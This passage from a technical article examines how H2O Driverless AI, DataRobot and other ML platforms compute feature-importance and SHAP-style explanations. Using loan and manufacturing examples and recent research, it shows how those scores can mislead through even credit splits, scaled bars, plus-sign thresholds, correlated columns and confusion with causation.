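The method can fail even when both columns matter equally overall. Suppose the default rates were instead 20% for younger low-income applicants, 0% for older high-income applicants and 10% for the other two groups. An older applicant with a low income would get a prediction of 10%, which is the average, so the combined feature and both its columns would get a value of zero. The correct values are +5 percentage points for income and −5 for age, but the loan officer would see both columns as irrelevant. The shares from any one feature always have the same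 sign, so the method can't show that one column raises the risk while another lowers it.

### Too much or too little credit for sex

If the two columns in the first example were sex and income, the lender's chart would give sex as much weight as income, even though the model makes the same prediction for men and women with the same income. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the model treats applicants differently because of their sex.

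The opposite error is probably more dangerous. Suppose the feature built from bill amount, education, marital status and sex adds 8 points to a woman's predicted risk, and all 8 are due to her sex. The even split gives each column 2 points. Any ordinary column with 3 points would rank above sex, and a list of the top four reasons might leave sex out, so nobody would have reason to look further.

Changing the column and running the model again would expose both errors. In the first example, switching the applicant's sex would leave the prediction at 15%. In the second, if men and women are equally common, it would lower the prediction by 16 points, from 8 above the average to 8 below it. Driverless AI has a tool for this called Sensitivity Analysis, and H2O's *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page* recommends using it on demographic columns. *Change Log* (2024) records that version 1.10.7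 added two more tools. One charts the average prediction for every combination of two columns' values. For age and income in the first example, it would show the prediction changing only with income. The other, the Friedman H-statistic, measures how far the joint effect of two columns departs from the sum of their separate effects. It would not reveal the error in that example, because age has no effect there and the joint effect therefore equals the sum. All of these tools are for the person who builds or reviews the model, and a loan officer who gets a list of scores in another program would not normally have them.

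### Kernel SHAP and its cost

The platform also offers Kernel SHAP, which doesn't have to split a combined feature's credit because it treats everything between the original columns and the prediction as one function. It makes many versions of the applicant's row, each with different original columns replaced, and runs them through that function. It then estimates the Shapley values from the results with a weighted linear regression. Replacing the age in the first example never changes the prediction, so age would get zero and income would get the full 5 points. Users have to turn this method on themselves.

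Kernel SHAP takes far more computing, even though it tries only a sample of the roughly 4.2 million combinations of the credit card model's 22 columns. According to *Original Feature Importance Explainer (Kernel SHAP) Demo*, its "auto" setting explains one prediction by evaluating the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of columns. For this model, that is 2,092 evaluations per customer, or about 209 million for 100,000 customers, the default sample size. H2O labels the method slow and limits it to 900 seconds by default.

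Its results are estimates too, and they are less stable when the sample of combinations is small. If the sample covers less than a fifth of the combinations, the default settings also select which columns to keep in the regression. The sample here covers far less than that, so a column with a small but real effect could get a score of exactly zero, which would matter if the column were sex.

### Why a vendor might prefer the even split

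Shapley values for the derived features are quick to compute because the tree libraries have a specialised algorithm for them, and dividing those values by two or four takes almost no time. *H2O Sonar Demo of Driverless AI MOJO Models*, which H2O ran in January 2026, labels the naive method as fast and as running by default.

Speed matters most once a model is in use. A lender may want reasons for every application as it arrives, and 2,000 extra model runs per applicant could be impractical. MOJO, the format in which H2O packages a finished model for use in other software, supports the even split for this purpose. *Shapley values support* explains how a live scoring service can return the scores with each prediction, for either the derived features or the original columns, though this takes two to three times as much memory. The even split also keeps the total unchanged and replaces names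 like `32_NumToCatTE` with names that staff recognise. Its errors may be minor if most of the model's important features come from single columns. A builder can keep the speed and avoid the errors by excluding the transformations that combine columns, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

H2O's detailed account of the method is for version 1.10, for which support ended in August 2025. *Driverless AI prior releases* lists 2.5.2, released on October 30, 2026, as the latest version. Driverless AI still seems to split the credit evenly. The newer *Explainer (Recipes) Expert Settings* includes a "Naive Shapley" setting under the scores for original features, and *Explainers* gives the same rule for H2O's separate library of explanation tools. The October and November entries in *H2O AI Managed Cloud release notes* (2026) mention no new explanation method for Driverless AI.

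### When the scores do not add up to the prediction

Anyone who adds up the scores and compares the total with the predicted probability will find that they don't match. For a model with two outcomes, the scores add up to a quantity *x* called the log-odds, which a further formula converts into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*Shapley values support* gives sample output for a dummy customer with a zero in every column. The 22 scores and a base value of −1.482 add up to −0.466, which the formula converts to 38.6%, the probability of default that the service returned. The score for sex is +0.050. It would raise the probability by 0.8 points (from 18.5% to 19.3%) if added to the base value alone, but by 1.2 points (from 37.4% to 38.6%) if added after all the other columns, so a decision-maker cannot read it as a fixed number of percentage points. The output also doesn't show whether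 the 0.050 came from a feature built on sex alone or is a share of a combined one.

Models that predict an amount can have a similar problem. The platform may train the model on a transformed amount, such as the logarithm of a house price, and the scores then add up to a logarithm instead of a price. H2O recommends the `identity_noclip` setting, which avoids this problem, to users who care about interpretability.

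Even after these conversions, the total may differ from the prediction because the platform calculates Shapley values with a fast approximation by default. Users have to turn the approximation off separately for each kind of Shapley chart. It is still on by default in the newer settings page.

### The surrogate-model tab

Another tab in Driverless AI contains surrogate models, which are trained on the original columns to imitate the predictions of the whole system, including its feature engineering. Surrogate models don't use combined features, so there is no credit to divide among the original columns, but they describe the imitation rather than the system itself. In *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, H2O calls the understanding they give "heuristic" and not mathematically precise.

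One of them is a decision tree. In H2O's credit card example, the tree predicts the lowest risk for customers who paid two particular monthly bills on time, which is easy to follow and seems reasonable. But the default tree is only three levels deep, so it sorts all customers into at most eight groups and makes one prediction for each. H2O warns that there are few guarantees that the tree accurately represents the real model, and displays the tree's average error so users can check.

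A variant of LIME called k-LIME sorts the customers into clusters and fits a linear model to the predictions in each cluster. It multiplies each weight in that model by the customer's corresponding value to get "reason codes", which the software also writes out in English. Another method, LOCO (leave one covariate out), removes one column at a time and records how the prediction changes. H2O illustrates both methods with an invented loan applicant whose predicted risk of default is 0.85.

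| Column | Value | k-LIME contribution | Prediction without the column | Change | Scaled LOCO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 30 | +0.30 | 0.99 | +0.14 | 1.00 |
| Credit score | 600 | +0.30 | 0.73 | −0.12 | 0.86 |
| Savings | 1,000 | +0.20 | 0.82 | −0.03 | 0.21 |

With a starting value of 0.10, the k-LIME contributions add up to 0.90, fairly close to the real prediction. They compare the applicant with somebody whose credit score is zero, though, and no such person exists. If the average credit score were 650, the Shapley value of this applicant's 600 in the same linear model would be 0.0005 × (600 − 650), or −0.025, which has the opposite sign. (The numbers are only an illustration, as the model in it treats a higher credit score as a sign of greater risk.)

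The two methods also disagree about debt. According to k-LIME, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio raises the risk by 0.30. In the LOCO calculation, removing the ratio raises the risk from 0.85 to 0.99, so its presence must have lowered the risk. The software then drops the plus and minus signs and scales the largest LOCO score to 1, which puts debt top of the LOCO chart. Debt is also joint top of the k-LIME reasons, so a reader who compared the two rankings would think they agreed. H2O suggests LOCO as a possible alternative where k-LIME fits the model badly, but acknowledges that it is hard to calculate an error rate that would show when LOCO's scores are questionable.

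## What DataRobot's importance bars and plus signs measure

DataRobot, like H2O, ranks columns by importance in more than one way. Green "Importance" bars on its data page show how well each column predicts the outcome by itself. The Feature Impact chart ranks columns by how much they contribute to a trained model, calculated either by shuffling columns or from SHAP values. The bars and the two versions of Feature Impact can rank the same columns differently. For individual predictions, DataRobot uses either SHAP or its own method, XEMP, which shows plus and minus signs.

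### The green bars on the data page

When a lender's analyst chooses the outcome to predict and starts the modelling, DataRobot lists the lender's columns in order of importance. According to DataRobot's *Modeling process*, the platform scores each column by fitting a small model that uses only that column and checking its accuracy on validation data, meaning rows outside the training data. The order therefore doesn't depend on the model that will later assess applicants. The maximum score is 1, a score of 0 means the column predicts no better than giving everyone the average, and a negative score means it predicts worse. The small models can follow curves, so age would still score well if the youngest and oldest borrowers defaulted most.

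The green bars cannot detect effects that depend on two columns together. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers are salaried and half self-employed, and half of each group has a fixed interest rate and half a variable one. The default rate is 20% for salaried borrowers with variable rates and for self-employed borrowers with fixed rates, and zero for everyone else. The default rate is then 10% for both kinds of job and both kinds of loan, so both green bars are empty. A model that combines the two columns can separate the risky groups from the safe ones, and both columns could rank high in its Feature Impact chart. A long green bar can also mislead, because a model may ignore that column if it is correlated with another.

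### Feature Impact by shuffling

The first version of Feature Impact is permutation importance. DataRobot shuffles the values in one column at a time and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. It uses 2,500 rows of training data by default, or up to 100,000 on request.

With a default rate of 5%, a random sample of 2,500 loans would contain only about 125 defaults. For data like this, the platform picks a sample closer to half defaults and half repayments and adjusts the weight of each row to compensate.

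Finally, it divides every drop by the largest one, so that the top feature always has an impact of 100%:

$$\text{bar}_j=100\%\times\frac{m-m_j}{\max_k\,(m-m_k)}$$

Here *m* is the model's accuracy on the intact sample and $m_j$ is its accuracy after the shuffling of column *j*. This last step makes the bars easy to compare with each other, but it also removes all information about how good the model is. Here are two invented loan models, with accuracy measured by AUC, on which a coin toss would score 0.5:

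| Shuffled column | Strong model: AUC | Loss | Weak model: AUC | Loss | Bar for both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | | 0.520 | | |
| Income | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.504 | 0.016 | 100% |
| Number of credit cards | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 50% |
| Time at current address | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.516 | 0.004 | 25% |

The second model is nearly useless, yet its chart is identical to the first model's. The analyst who built it can look up its accuracy elsewhere on the platform, but a manager who sees the chart in a presentation can't, and might reasonably take a full-length bar for income to mean that income predicts the outcome well. The command described in DataRobot's *GetFeatureImpact* gives programmers the raw losses, which the chart omits, along with the scaled ones.

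Importance scores also depend on the accuracy measure. AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks the cases. If shuffling a column changes many predicted risks a little but leaves the order of the borrowers almost intact, AUC will hardly change and the column will look unimportant. DataRobot warns that AUC may be a poor choice for this reason. Some features get negative scores because the model did better with their columns shuffled. DataRobot attributes these scores to random noise and suggests removing the features.

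### Feature Impact from SHAP values

The second version starts with 5,000 rows of training data by default, again with a maximum of 100,000. DataRobot computes the SHAP values for each row, drops their plus and minus signs, and averages them for each feature:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{ij}|$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature *j* in row *i*, and *n* is the number of rows. It then scales the top feature to 100%, with the same effect as before. Average shares of 8, 4 and 2 percentage points produce the same bars as average shares of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Programmers can again retrieve the raw values, as DataRobot's *SHAP* shows.

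The formula uses predictions but not outcomes, so this version measures how much a column moves the predictions, whether or not it moves them in the right direction. Suppose that, by coincidence, borrowers in the training data who applied at a weekend defaulted more often, and the model learned to add ten points of risk to weekend applications. If half of all applications arrive at weekends, the SHAP values are +5 for those and −5 for the rest. Their average size is 5, which could put the column high in the chart. Shuffling might not expose the mistake either, because DataRobot shuffles training data, where the coincidence holds and the column improves accuracy.

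If both measures were calculated on new loans, shuffling the weekend column would not reduce accuracy on average, so the column's permutation importance would fall to about zero or below. Its SHAP importance would still be 5, because the model would still add ten points to every weekend application.

DataRobot describes the SHAP version as faster and more reliable on small samples, but only the permutation version can identify redundant features. It computes the permutation version automatically for the model it recommends, while users have to request the SHAP version. Its older interface, DataRobot Classic, also has an importance measure that works only for tree-based models. In Classic, DataRobot keeps the methods on separate screens because users might be confused to see the same chart with different results. This separation also makes people less likely to notice when a column's rank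 depends on the method.

Both versions of Feature Impact score the columns that went into the modelling, which can include those built by Feature Discovery, but not features that the model derives later. Shuffling does this easily because the shuffled values pass through all the later steps. SHAP may need an extra step to convert values for the derived features into values for the input columns. *Systems and Methods for Machine Learning Model Interpretation*, a DataRobot patent application (Romanowsky, Bowns and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of a loan model whose three text columns contain the loan's purpose, the applicant's job title and a note. The model turns them into six scores, one for each column and one for the similarity of each pair. The inventors propose passing each score's Shapley value back to its parent columns. One option they list is an equal split, which would have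 the same faults as H2O's. Others divide the credit according to the processing steps or the form of the calculation. The application doesn't show which option the product uses.

### How XEMP explains one prediction

XEMP stands for "exemplar-based explanations of model predictions". The algorithm is proprietary, but DataRobot's *Prediction Explanations overview* outlines it. The method considers at most 50 features, chosen by their Feature Impact, and up to ten values of each. These values, the exemplars, come from the validation data. To explain a new case, the platform makes synthetic copies of its row, each with one feature's value replaced by an exemplar. The effect on the prediction determines that feature's strength.

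These strengths differ from SHAP values for the applicant with many credit cards and no job. The applicant's predicted risk was 50%, and the average was 5%. Replacing only the card count with other people's would lower the prediction to 15% on average, and replacing only the employment status would lower it to 20%. If the exemplars are typical of the lender's borrowers, the strengths are about 35 and 30 points. They add up to 65 points, although the prediction is only 45 points above average, because each strength includes all of the extra risk from having both problems at once. SHAP splits that extra risk between the two features and gives 25 and 20 points.

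In other cases, changing one feature at a time gives important features too little credit. For example, a model might predict a risk of about 60% for anyone who is out of work or has been bankrupt, and about 5% for everyone else. For an applicant with both problems, replacing either the employment status or the bankruptcy alone leaves the prediction at about 60%, because the other problem is enough to keep it there. Both features would get a strength of zero, so the only two facts that matter would be missing from the list of reasons or at the bottom of it.

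XEMP's limit of 50 features can also exclude a reason for a prediction. In DataRobot's banana-buying example, Feature Discovery kept 68 features, so XEMP would have to omit at least 18. XEMP selects features by global importance, so it could omit a rare but decisive one, such as a past bankruptcy.

### From strengths to plus signs

Staff usually see symbols instead of numerical strengths. Three plus signs mean a strong positive effect, two a medium one and one a weak one, while minus signs show negative effects. In the hospital example in DataRobot's *XEMP Prediction Explanations*, a patient has an 89.4% chance of readmission, and the explanation includes the patient's weight, three emergency visits and 25 medications, all with strong positive effects.

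A plus sign means that the value raises the prediction, so it counts against a loan applicant if the model predicts default. A value's signs can also be the opposite of what the overall prediction would suggest. In DataRobot's example, a 107-year-old woman with a broken hip and excellent blood pressure has a very high predicted risk of readmission. Her blood pressure still gets minus signs, because the risk would be even higher without it.

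To choose the symbols, DataRobot divides each strength by the combined size of the ten largest strengths in the same row, ignoring their signs:

$$q_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_{k\in T}|s_k|}$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of feature *i* and *T* contains the row's ten strongest features. The result, *q*, is the normalized score. Since the divisor comes from the row itself, it is small when nothing in the row has much effect. Here are two invented applicants assessed by a model with ten features, with strengths in percentage points:

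| Feature | First applicant: strength | Second applicant: strength | *q* for both | Symbols for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of credit cards | +20 | +2.0 | 0.40 | `+++` |
| Out of work | +12 | +1.2 | 0.24 | `+++` |
| Income | −8 | −0.8 | −0.16 | `--` |
| Time at current address | +2 | +0.2 | 0.04 | `+` |
| Six other features, combined size | 8 | 0.8 | | |

The effect sizes add up to 50 points for the first applicant and 5 for the second. If the first applicant's predicted risk is 45%, a more typical number of credit cards would lower it to 25%. If the second's is 7%, the same change would lower it to 5%. The loan officer sees three plus signs for credit cards in both files. A two-point effect gets three plus signs in the second file, for the cards, but only one in the first, for the time at the address.

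The thresholds also depend on the number of features in the model. For models with three to nine features, DataRobot's *XEMP qualitative strength* gives a lower threshold of 1/(2*n*) and an upper one of 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of features. Models with two features, or with ten or more, have fixed thresholds.

| Features in the model | One sign | Two signs | Three signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 0.25 | up to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
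| 4 | up to 0.125 | up to 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| 8 | up to 0.0625 | up to 0.25 | above 0.25 |
| 10 or more | up to 0.05 | up to 0.2 | above 0.2 |

A normalized score of 0.3 therefore earns three plus signs in an eight-feature model and two in a four-feature model. There is some logic to this, because three signs mean that a feature scores more than twice the 1/*n* it would get if all the features in the row had equal effects. But only one feature in a four-feature model can earn three signs for any given case, while up to three can in an eight-feature model. If the lender replaced one of these models with the other, the officer's sense of what counts as a strong reason would no longer apply, and the screen would not show that the scale had changed.

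Scores between -0.001 and 0.001 appear as three greyed-out symbols, which mean the effect is trivial. On a black-and-white printout, readers could easily mistake them for the strongest rating.

The conversion to plus signs can also hide XEMP's blind spot. For the applicant who is out of work and has been bankrupt, both of these important features have a strength of zero. If the model also makes small adjustments for other features, the divisor contains only their strengths. A feature that adds half a percentage point to a risk of 60% could then get three plus signs, and the officer would have no reason to doubt them.

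Software can retrieve the raw strengths. DataRobot's *Prediction Explanations for deployment (Serverless)* gives a sample response for a 62-year-old male ship passenger. His sex has a strength of −0.671 and his age −0.633, both with three minus signs, while his fare has −0.353 and two minus signs. The response doesn't include the normalized scores. A company that builds its own screen for loan officers could show the raw strengths, so that the officers could distinguish the two applicants in the first table.

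### DataRobot's own comparison of XEMP and SHAP

DataRobot says the two methods usually give similar results, though with different values. It recommends SHAP for explaining exactly how a prediction gets from the average to its final amount, and XEMP for finding the single features whose values make the most difference compared with an average case. SHAP is open source, which makes it easier for regulators to audit, has no limit on the number of columns, and is 5 to 20 times faster. XEMP works for every type of model, but SHAP does not in the older interface.

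The same page cautions that both methods' calculations "do not fully explain how a prediction is computed". For that, it refers readers to a tab that lists coefficients (the weights in a model's formula) and details of the preprocessing. This is useful for a linear model, but tree-based models such as XGBoost don't have a short list of weights to look up. Even for a linear model, a loan officer would need some statistical training to combine the weights and preprocessing steps into a prediction.

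SHAP's main advantage for a careful reader is that its scores have a fixed total, so the reader can see when an explanation is incomplete. In another of DataRobot's sample responses, the average prediction is 39.6% and the patient's is 31.1%. The two reasons listed are nine diagnoses, at +5.3 points, and no inpatient visits, at −4.9 points, which nearly cancel out. The response also gives a remainder of −9.0 points for all the features not listed, which is larger than the whole 8.5-point difference from the average. A screen that showed only the two reasons would give staff almost no explanation of why this patient's risk is below average. If it also showed the remainder, they could at least see that something was missing and ask for a longer list. XEMP's strengths have no fixed total, so the platform can't calculate a comparable remainder.

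The units of a SHAP score depend on the algorithm that produced it, and DataRobot's *SHAP reference* explains that the platform picks a different algorithm for each type of model. The general-purpose algorithm gives scores in the same units as the prediction, while those for particular types, such as tree-based models, may give them in log-odds. A score of +0.4 could therefore mean that the predicted risk rises by 40 percentage points in one loan model, but from, say, 5% to about 7.3% in another.

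According to DataRobot's *Individual Prediction Explanations (XEMP)*, the newer interface uses XEMP only for anomaly detection, clustering, and models that choose among more than two categories, and uses SHAP for all other models. DataRobot's *Individual Prediction Explanations* describes the SHAP display, which lists each feature's score as a number and a bar, the feature's value in that case, and a histogram of its values in the data. The histogram would show an officer whether having seven credit cards is unusual.

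The older interface still uses XEMP unless the builder chooses SHAP before starting the project. According to DataRobot's documentation, XEMP is also the default when other software requests explanations from a model in use. Only XEMP produces the plus and minus signs. The analyst who builds a default model might therefore check it with numerical SHAP scores, while the loan officer, working in a different program, sees XEMP's plus and minus signs for the same model.

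Some cases may come with no explanation. By default, the XEMP screen shows explanations for only the highest and lowest tenth of predictions, with three reasons each. This saves time, since XEMP can make predictions up to 100 times slower, but the borderline applications a loan officer has to think hardest about may well fall in the middle.

### What other platforms show

Qlik calculates its SHAP chart from held-back data, according to its *SHAP importance in experiment training*, whereas DataRobot uses training data. This makes only a limited difference, because a model that has learned a false pattern, such as the weekend effect, also applies it to held-back cases.

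Qlik's permutation chart uses the calculation from scikit-learn, a widely used open-source library. Qlik's *Understanding permutation importance* tells users to expect different rankings from different algorithms trained on the same data. If several algorithms are about equally accurate, Qlik suggests choosing the one whose top features seem most intuitive to people who know the business. This is sensible advice for getting a model that staff will accept, but it weakens the chart as a check on the model. An analyst who picks the model with the most plausible chart can't then use that plausibility as evidence that the model is right.

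Google's Vertex AI provides local scores, called feature attributions, for predictions such as the length of a bike ride. Users get them by requesting an explanation with the prediction, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* suggests aggregating them over the training data to learn how the model works overall.

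Amazon's SageMaker Canvas, a tool for building models without code, gives each column a percentage called column impact. According to AWS's *Evaluate your model's performance*, a column with an impact of 25% gets a quarter of the weight in a prediction. A single overall percentage cannot show whether a column matters a great deal for some people and very little for others, though readers could easily take it to mean that a quarter of every prediction comes from that column.

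These percentages are shares of a total, whereas DataRobot's are relative to the top feature. If both platforms started from the same raw scores for income, credit cards and time at address, DataRobot's bars of 100%, 50% and 25% would become about 57%, 29% and 14% in Canvas. A reader couldn't use either set of percentages to tell the strong loan model from the nearly useless one, although Canvas displays the model's accuracy score on the same tab.

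## Where importance scores mislead

DataRobot's documentation introduces prediction explanations with a fictional user, Sam, a business analyst at a large manufacturing firm. Sam has little data science expertise but has successfully used the platform to predict which products will fail, and her manager now wants recommendations for reducing the defect rate. Sam generates explanations for the expected failures, combines them to find the "key drivers", and gives her team a report to help it address the causes.

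The explanations show Sam which columns move the model's predictions, but not whether changing those things in the factory would prevent defects. Suppose technicians visit a machine more often once it starts producing faulty parts. The number of recent visits then predicts defects and gets a large positive score, and a reader who thought the visits caused the defects would cut maintenance.

Sam would probably not be misled by that case, but others are harder. *cc-Shapley* (2026) deals with suppressor variables, which help a model only by correcting another column. For example, a sensor's reading might rise both when a part has a flaw and when the workshop is hot. A good model subtracts the effect of the heat, so on a hot day the temperature column gets a negative share, as if heat prevented defects, although it has no effect on them. A column that measures something that does prevent defects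 can also get a negative share, and staff cannot tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

### Predictive columns that are not causes

The developers of SHAP warn against Sam's kind of inference in their documentation. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription business and train an XGBoost model to predict who will renew. They wrote the rules that generate the data, so they know the true effect of every column. The three columns with the highest global SHAP scores would all mislead a manager about their effect on renewal.

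| Column | Pattern in the SHAP scores | True effect on renewal | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Bigger discounts, fewer renewals | Slightly positive | Sales staff offer more to customers who seem likely to leave |
| Advertising spending | More spending, more renewals | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often |

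The model could be excellent for forecasting revenue, since customers who report bugs do renew more often. The scores were also right about one cause, the state of the economy, because in the simulation it is unrelated to the other columns and to anything unmeasured, which is rare for a column in a real company's data.

An experiment would give Sam the best further evidence. If curing temperature topped her chart, the factory could cure a random half of its batches at a lower temperature and compare the defect rates. The random choice ensures that the two halves don't differ systematically in anything else.

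When an experiment is impossible, an analyst can draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and adjust for whatever influences both the suspected cause and the outcome. Dillon and colleagues do this for advertising with a method called double machine learning. One model predicts advertising spending from the columns that spending doesn't influence, including usage and upgrades, and another predicts renewal from the same columns. They then check whether the unexplained part of spending predicts the unexplained part of renewal. It doesn't (*p* = 0.85), which is correct. But the method can adjust only for columns in the data, and nobody measured how much customers need the product, so it could not correct the findings on bugs and discounts.

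Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, adds that changing one input and rerunning an ordinary model can give a wrong what-if answer, because the change would also alter other inputs. A lower curing temperature might lengthen the drying time, but Sam's model would still use the old drying time. Zapata Gonzalez builds separate models that follow a causal graph and passes each change through them. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead estimates a causal graph from the data and adjusts the SHAP scores to fit it. Both methods depend on the graph, and Zapata Gonzalez acknowledges that nobody can fully confirm a causal graph in practice.

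*Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025) divides a force curve recorded during production into four phases and scores the importance of each. It sets out to verify the scores by training another model with an important phase altered. If accuracy falls, the phase matters to fault detection. An operator might reasonably trust the system more after this test, but would still not know which machine setting produces the faults.

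### Correlated columns

Importance scores become unreliable, even as descriptions of a model, when columns are correlated. DataRobot warns that correlated columns can change its Feature Impact results, depending on the algorithm. It says that impact spreads evenly over these columns in tree models but concentrates on one of them in linear models with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the model's weights and so pushes many of them to zero.

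Suppose a lender's table contains two nearly identical columns, income from the application form and income from payroll records. One linear model puts all the weight on the payroll column and another splits it equally between the two, yet their predictions are practically the same. The form column has no importance in the first model's chart, so a reader might conclude that the lender could stop asking for it. That is true only as long as the payroll column remains.

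The second chart is misleading in a less obvious way. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that shuffling column *j* increases the total squared error by an average of

$$2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the column's weight. The weight is squared, so halving it cuts the score to a quarter. If payroll income alone would score 100, each of the two half-weighted columns scores 25, and with four copies of the same information each would score about 6. Income could sink to the middle of the chart even though the model relies on it as much as ever. SHAP scores shrink less, to 50 each for two columns and 25 each for four, because they are proportional to the weight itself.

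DataRobot's remark about trees fits random forests better than gradient boosting, according to *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026). Random forests train their trees independently, so chance differences between trees average out. Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost and LightGBM, trains each tree on the errors left by earlier trees. Whichever of two similar columns the first tree picks takes much of the signal, so later trees gain less from using the other. In tests with a correlation of 0.9, the column picked first appeared in 1.3 times as many splits as its counterparts when the trees were three levels deep, and in 2.5 times as many when they were ten levels deep.

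Chance in training can decide which column ranks first. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Over 20 retrainings on the same data, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The main reason in an applicant's refusal letter would then depend on a random number. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found rankings that changed with retraining in 68% of the datasets.

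They also prove that no ranking of correlated columns can simultaneously match the scores of whichever model is in use, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of columns in order. If one good model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio, any fixed order of the two columns will be wrong for one of the models. Caraker and colleagues propose giving up the complete order. They train at least 25 models, average the SHAP scores, and report a tie where the difference is too small to trust, which reduces reversals to below 1%. This is a sensible way to learn what models of a given type tend to use, but an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them needs an explanation of the one model that assessed them.

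### Shuffling that creates impossible rows

Permutation importance has a further problem with correlated columns. If a medical table records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's predictions for them are more or less arbitrary, but any errors still count towards the importance of pregnancy.

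Hooker and Mentch measured the effect with simulated data, in work they later published with Zhou as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten columns plus a little noise. The first five columns had a weight of 1, the sixth 0, and the other four 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows, shuffled each column to rank its importance, and averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions. When the columns were independent, all the models ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still ranked the columns correctly, but the forests and networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three columns with a weight of 1, and often above the column with a weight of 1.2.

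A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on the first of two columns. The columns were correlated, so the data lay along a diagonal from low values of both to high values of both. Shuffling moved many points into the empty corners, where one value is high and the other low. A tree has no data there, so its predictions are based on data from one end of the diagonal or the other. Its predictions therefore changed when the second column changed, and that column gained importance even though it had no effect on the outcome.

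The remedies avoid asking the model about rows that could not exist:

- shuffle a column only among rows that are otherwise similar, for example pregnancy among women of similar age
- remove the column, train a new model and compare the accuracy
- shuffle the column and train a new model on the shuffled data

In the simulation, these approaches gave the same order of columns for every type of model. They can also change the rankings on real data. In a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 columns, temperature ranked as important after ordinary shuffling but as quite unimportant when Hooker and Mentch retrained the model on the shuffled column. These approaches require either more computing or a good model of how the columns relate to each other. They also give low scores to columns that can substitute for one another. Removing either of the lender's two income columns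 would hardly reduce accuracy, so both would look unimportant, and only removing them together would show how much income matters.

The correct score for such a column depends partly on how importance is defined. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, count only the information that a column adds to the others. They repeated the ten-column test and calculated that, by this standard, the correct score for each of the first two columns falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. Scores from ordinary shuffling do not reflect this drop. Their method predicts each column from the rest and shuffles only the part it cannot predict, on a transformed scale that keeps the new values within the original range. Its scores were close to the correct ones for linear models and neural networks, but varied more for random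 forests.

SHAP can have the same problem, because it also fills in columns with values from other rows. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression with interaction terms on Boston house prices. For one house with an actual value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, the property tax column had a SHAP value of 448. The calculation had used imaginary versions of the house, including one with a predicted price of −1000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, which is some reassurance for users of tree models.

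### Four loan models with the same scores

Scores can mislead even when features are not correlated. In the earlier loan example, the model predicted a risk of 50% against an average of 5%, and SHAP assigned 25 points to the credit cards and 20 to unemployment. That model predicted 20% for the cards alone and 15% for unemployment alone. Suppose another model predicts 30% and 25% instead, with the same average and combined risk. The cards now add 25 points whether they come first or second, and unemployment always adds 20. SHAP therefore gives both models the same scores, even though they predict different risks for an applicant with only one of the two factors.

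In general, if the cards alone give a risk of *c* and unemployment alone gives *u*, the share of the cards is

$$\phi_{\text{cards}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(c-5)+(50-u)\bigr]$$

This equals 25 whenever *c* is five points higher than *u*, so many different models produce the same explanation.

| Cards alone | Unemployment alone | Extra points from having both | SHAP shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | +40 | cards +25, unemployment +20 |
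| 20% | 15% | +20 | cards +25, unemployment +20 |
| 30% | 25% | 0 | cards +25, unemployment +20 |
| 50% | 45% | −40 | cards +25, unemployment +20 |

The first column also shows what the applicant's average risk would be if they kept the cards but had another borrower's employment status. It would fall from 50% to 10% in the first model, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, but stay at 50% in the fourth, where the cards alone are enough to produce it. A loan officer would see the same list under the first and fourth models, but advice to reapply after finding a job would be excellent under the first and useless under the fourth.

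A display with two numbers per feature would show the difference. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) proposes separating a feature's standalone effect from its interaction with the others. In the second model, the cards add 15 points by themselves and 35 when the unemployment is also taken into account, while in the third they add 25 in both cases. The officer would have more to read, and the number of combinations grows with the number of features.

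### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a theorem about this kind of ambiguity for explanation methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate feature effects, it scores each feature only on that feature's own effect.

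The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values around the applicant's own, and the comparison data must include values outside the range the user wants to ask about. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

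Suppose a user wants to tell from the score whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk. The user needs a rule, such as "a positive score means that it would rise". Let sensitivity be the rate at which the rule is guaranteed to recognise models where the risk rises, and specificity the guaranteed rate for models where it falls. Under the two conditions, every possible rule satisfies

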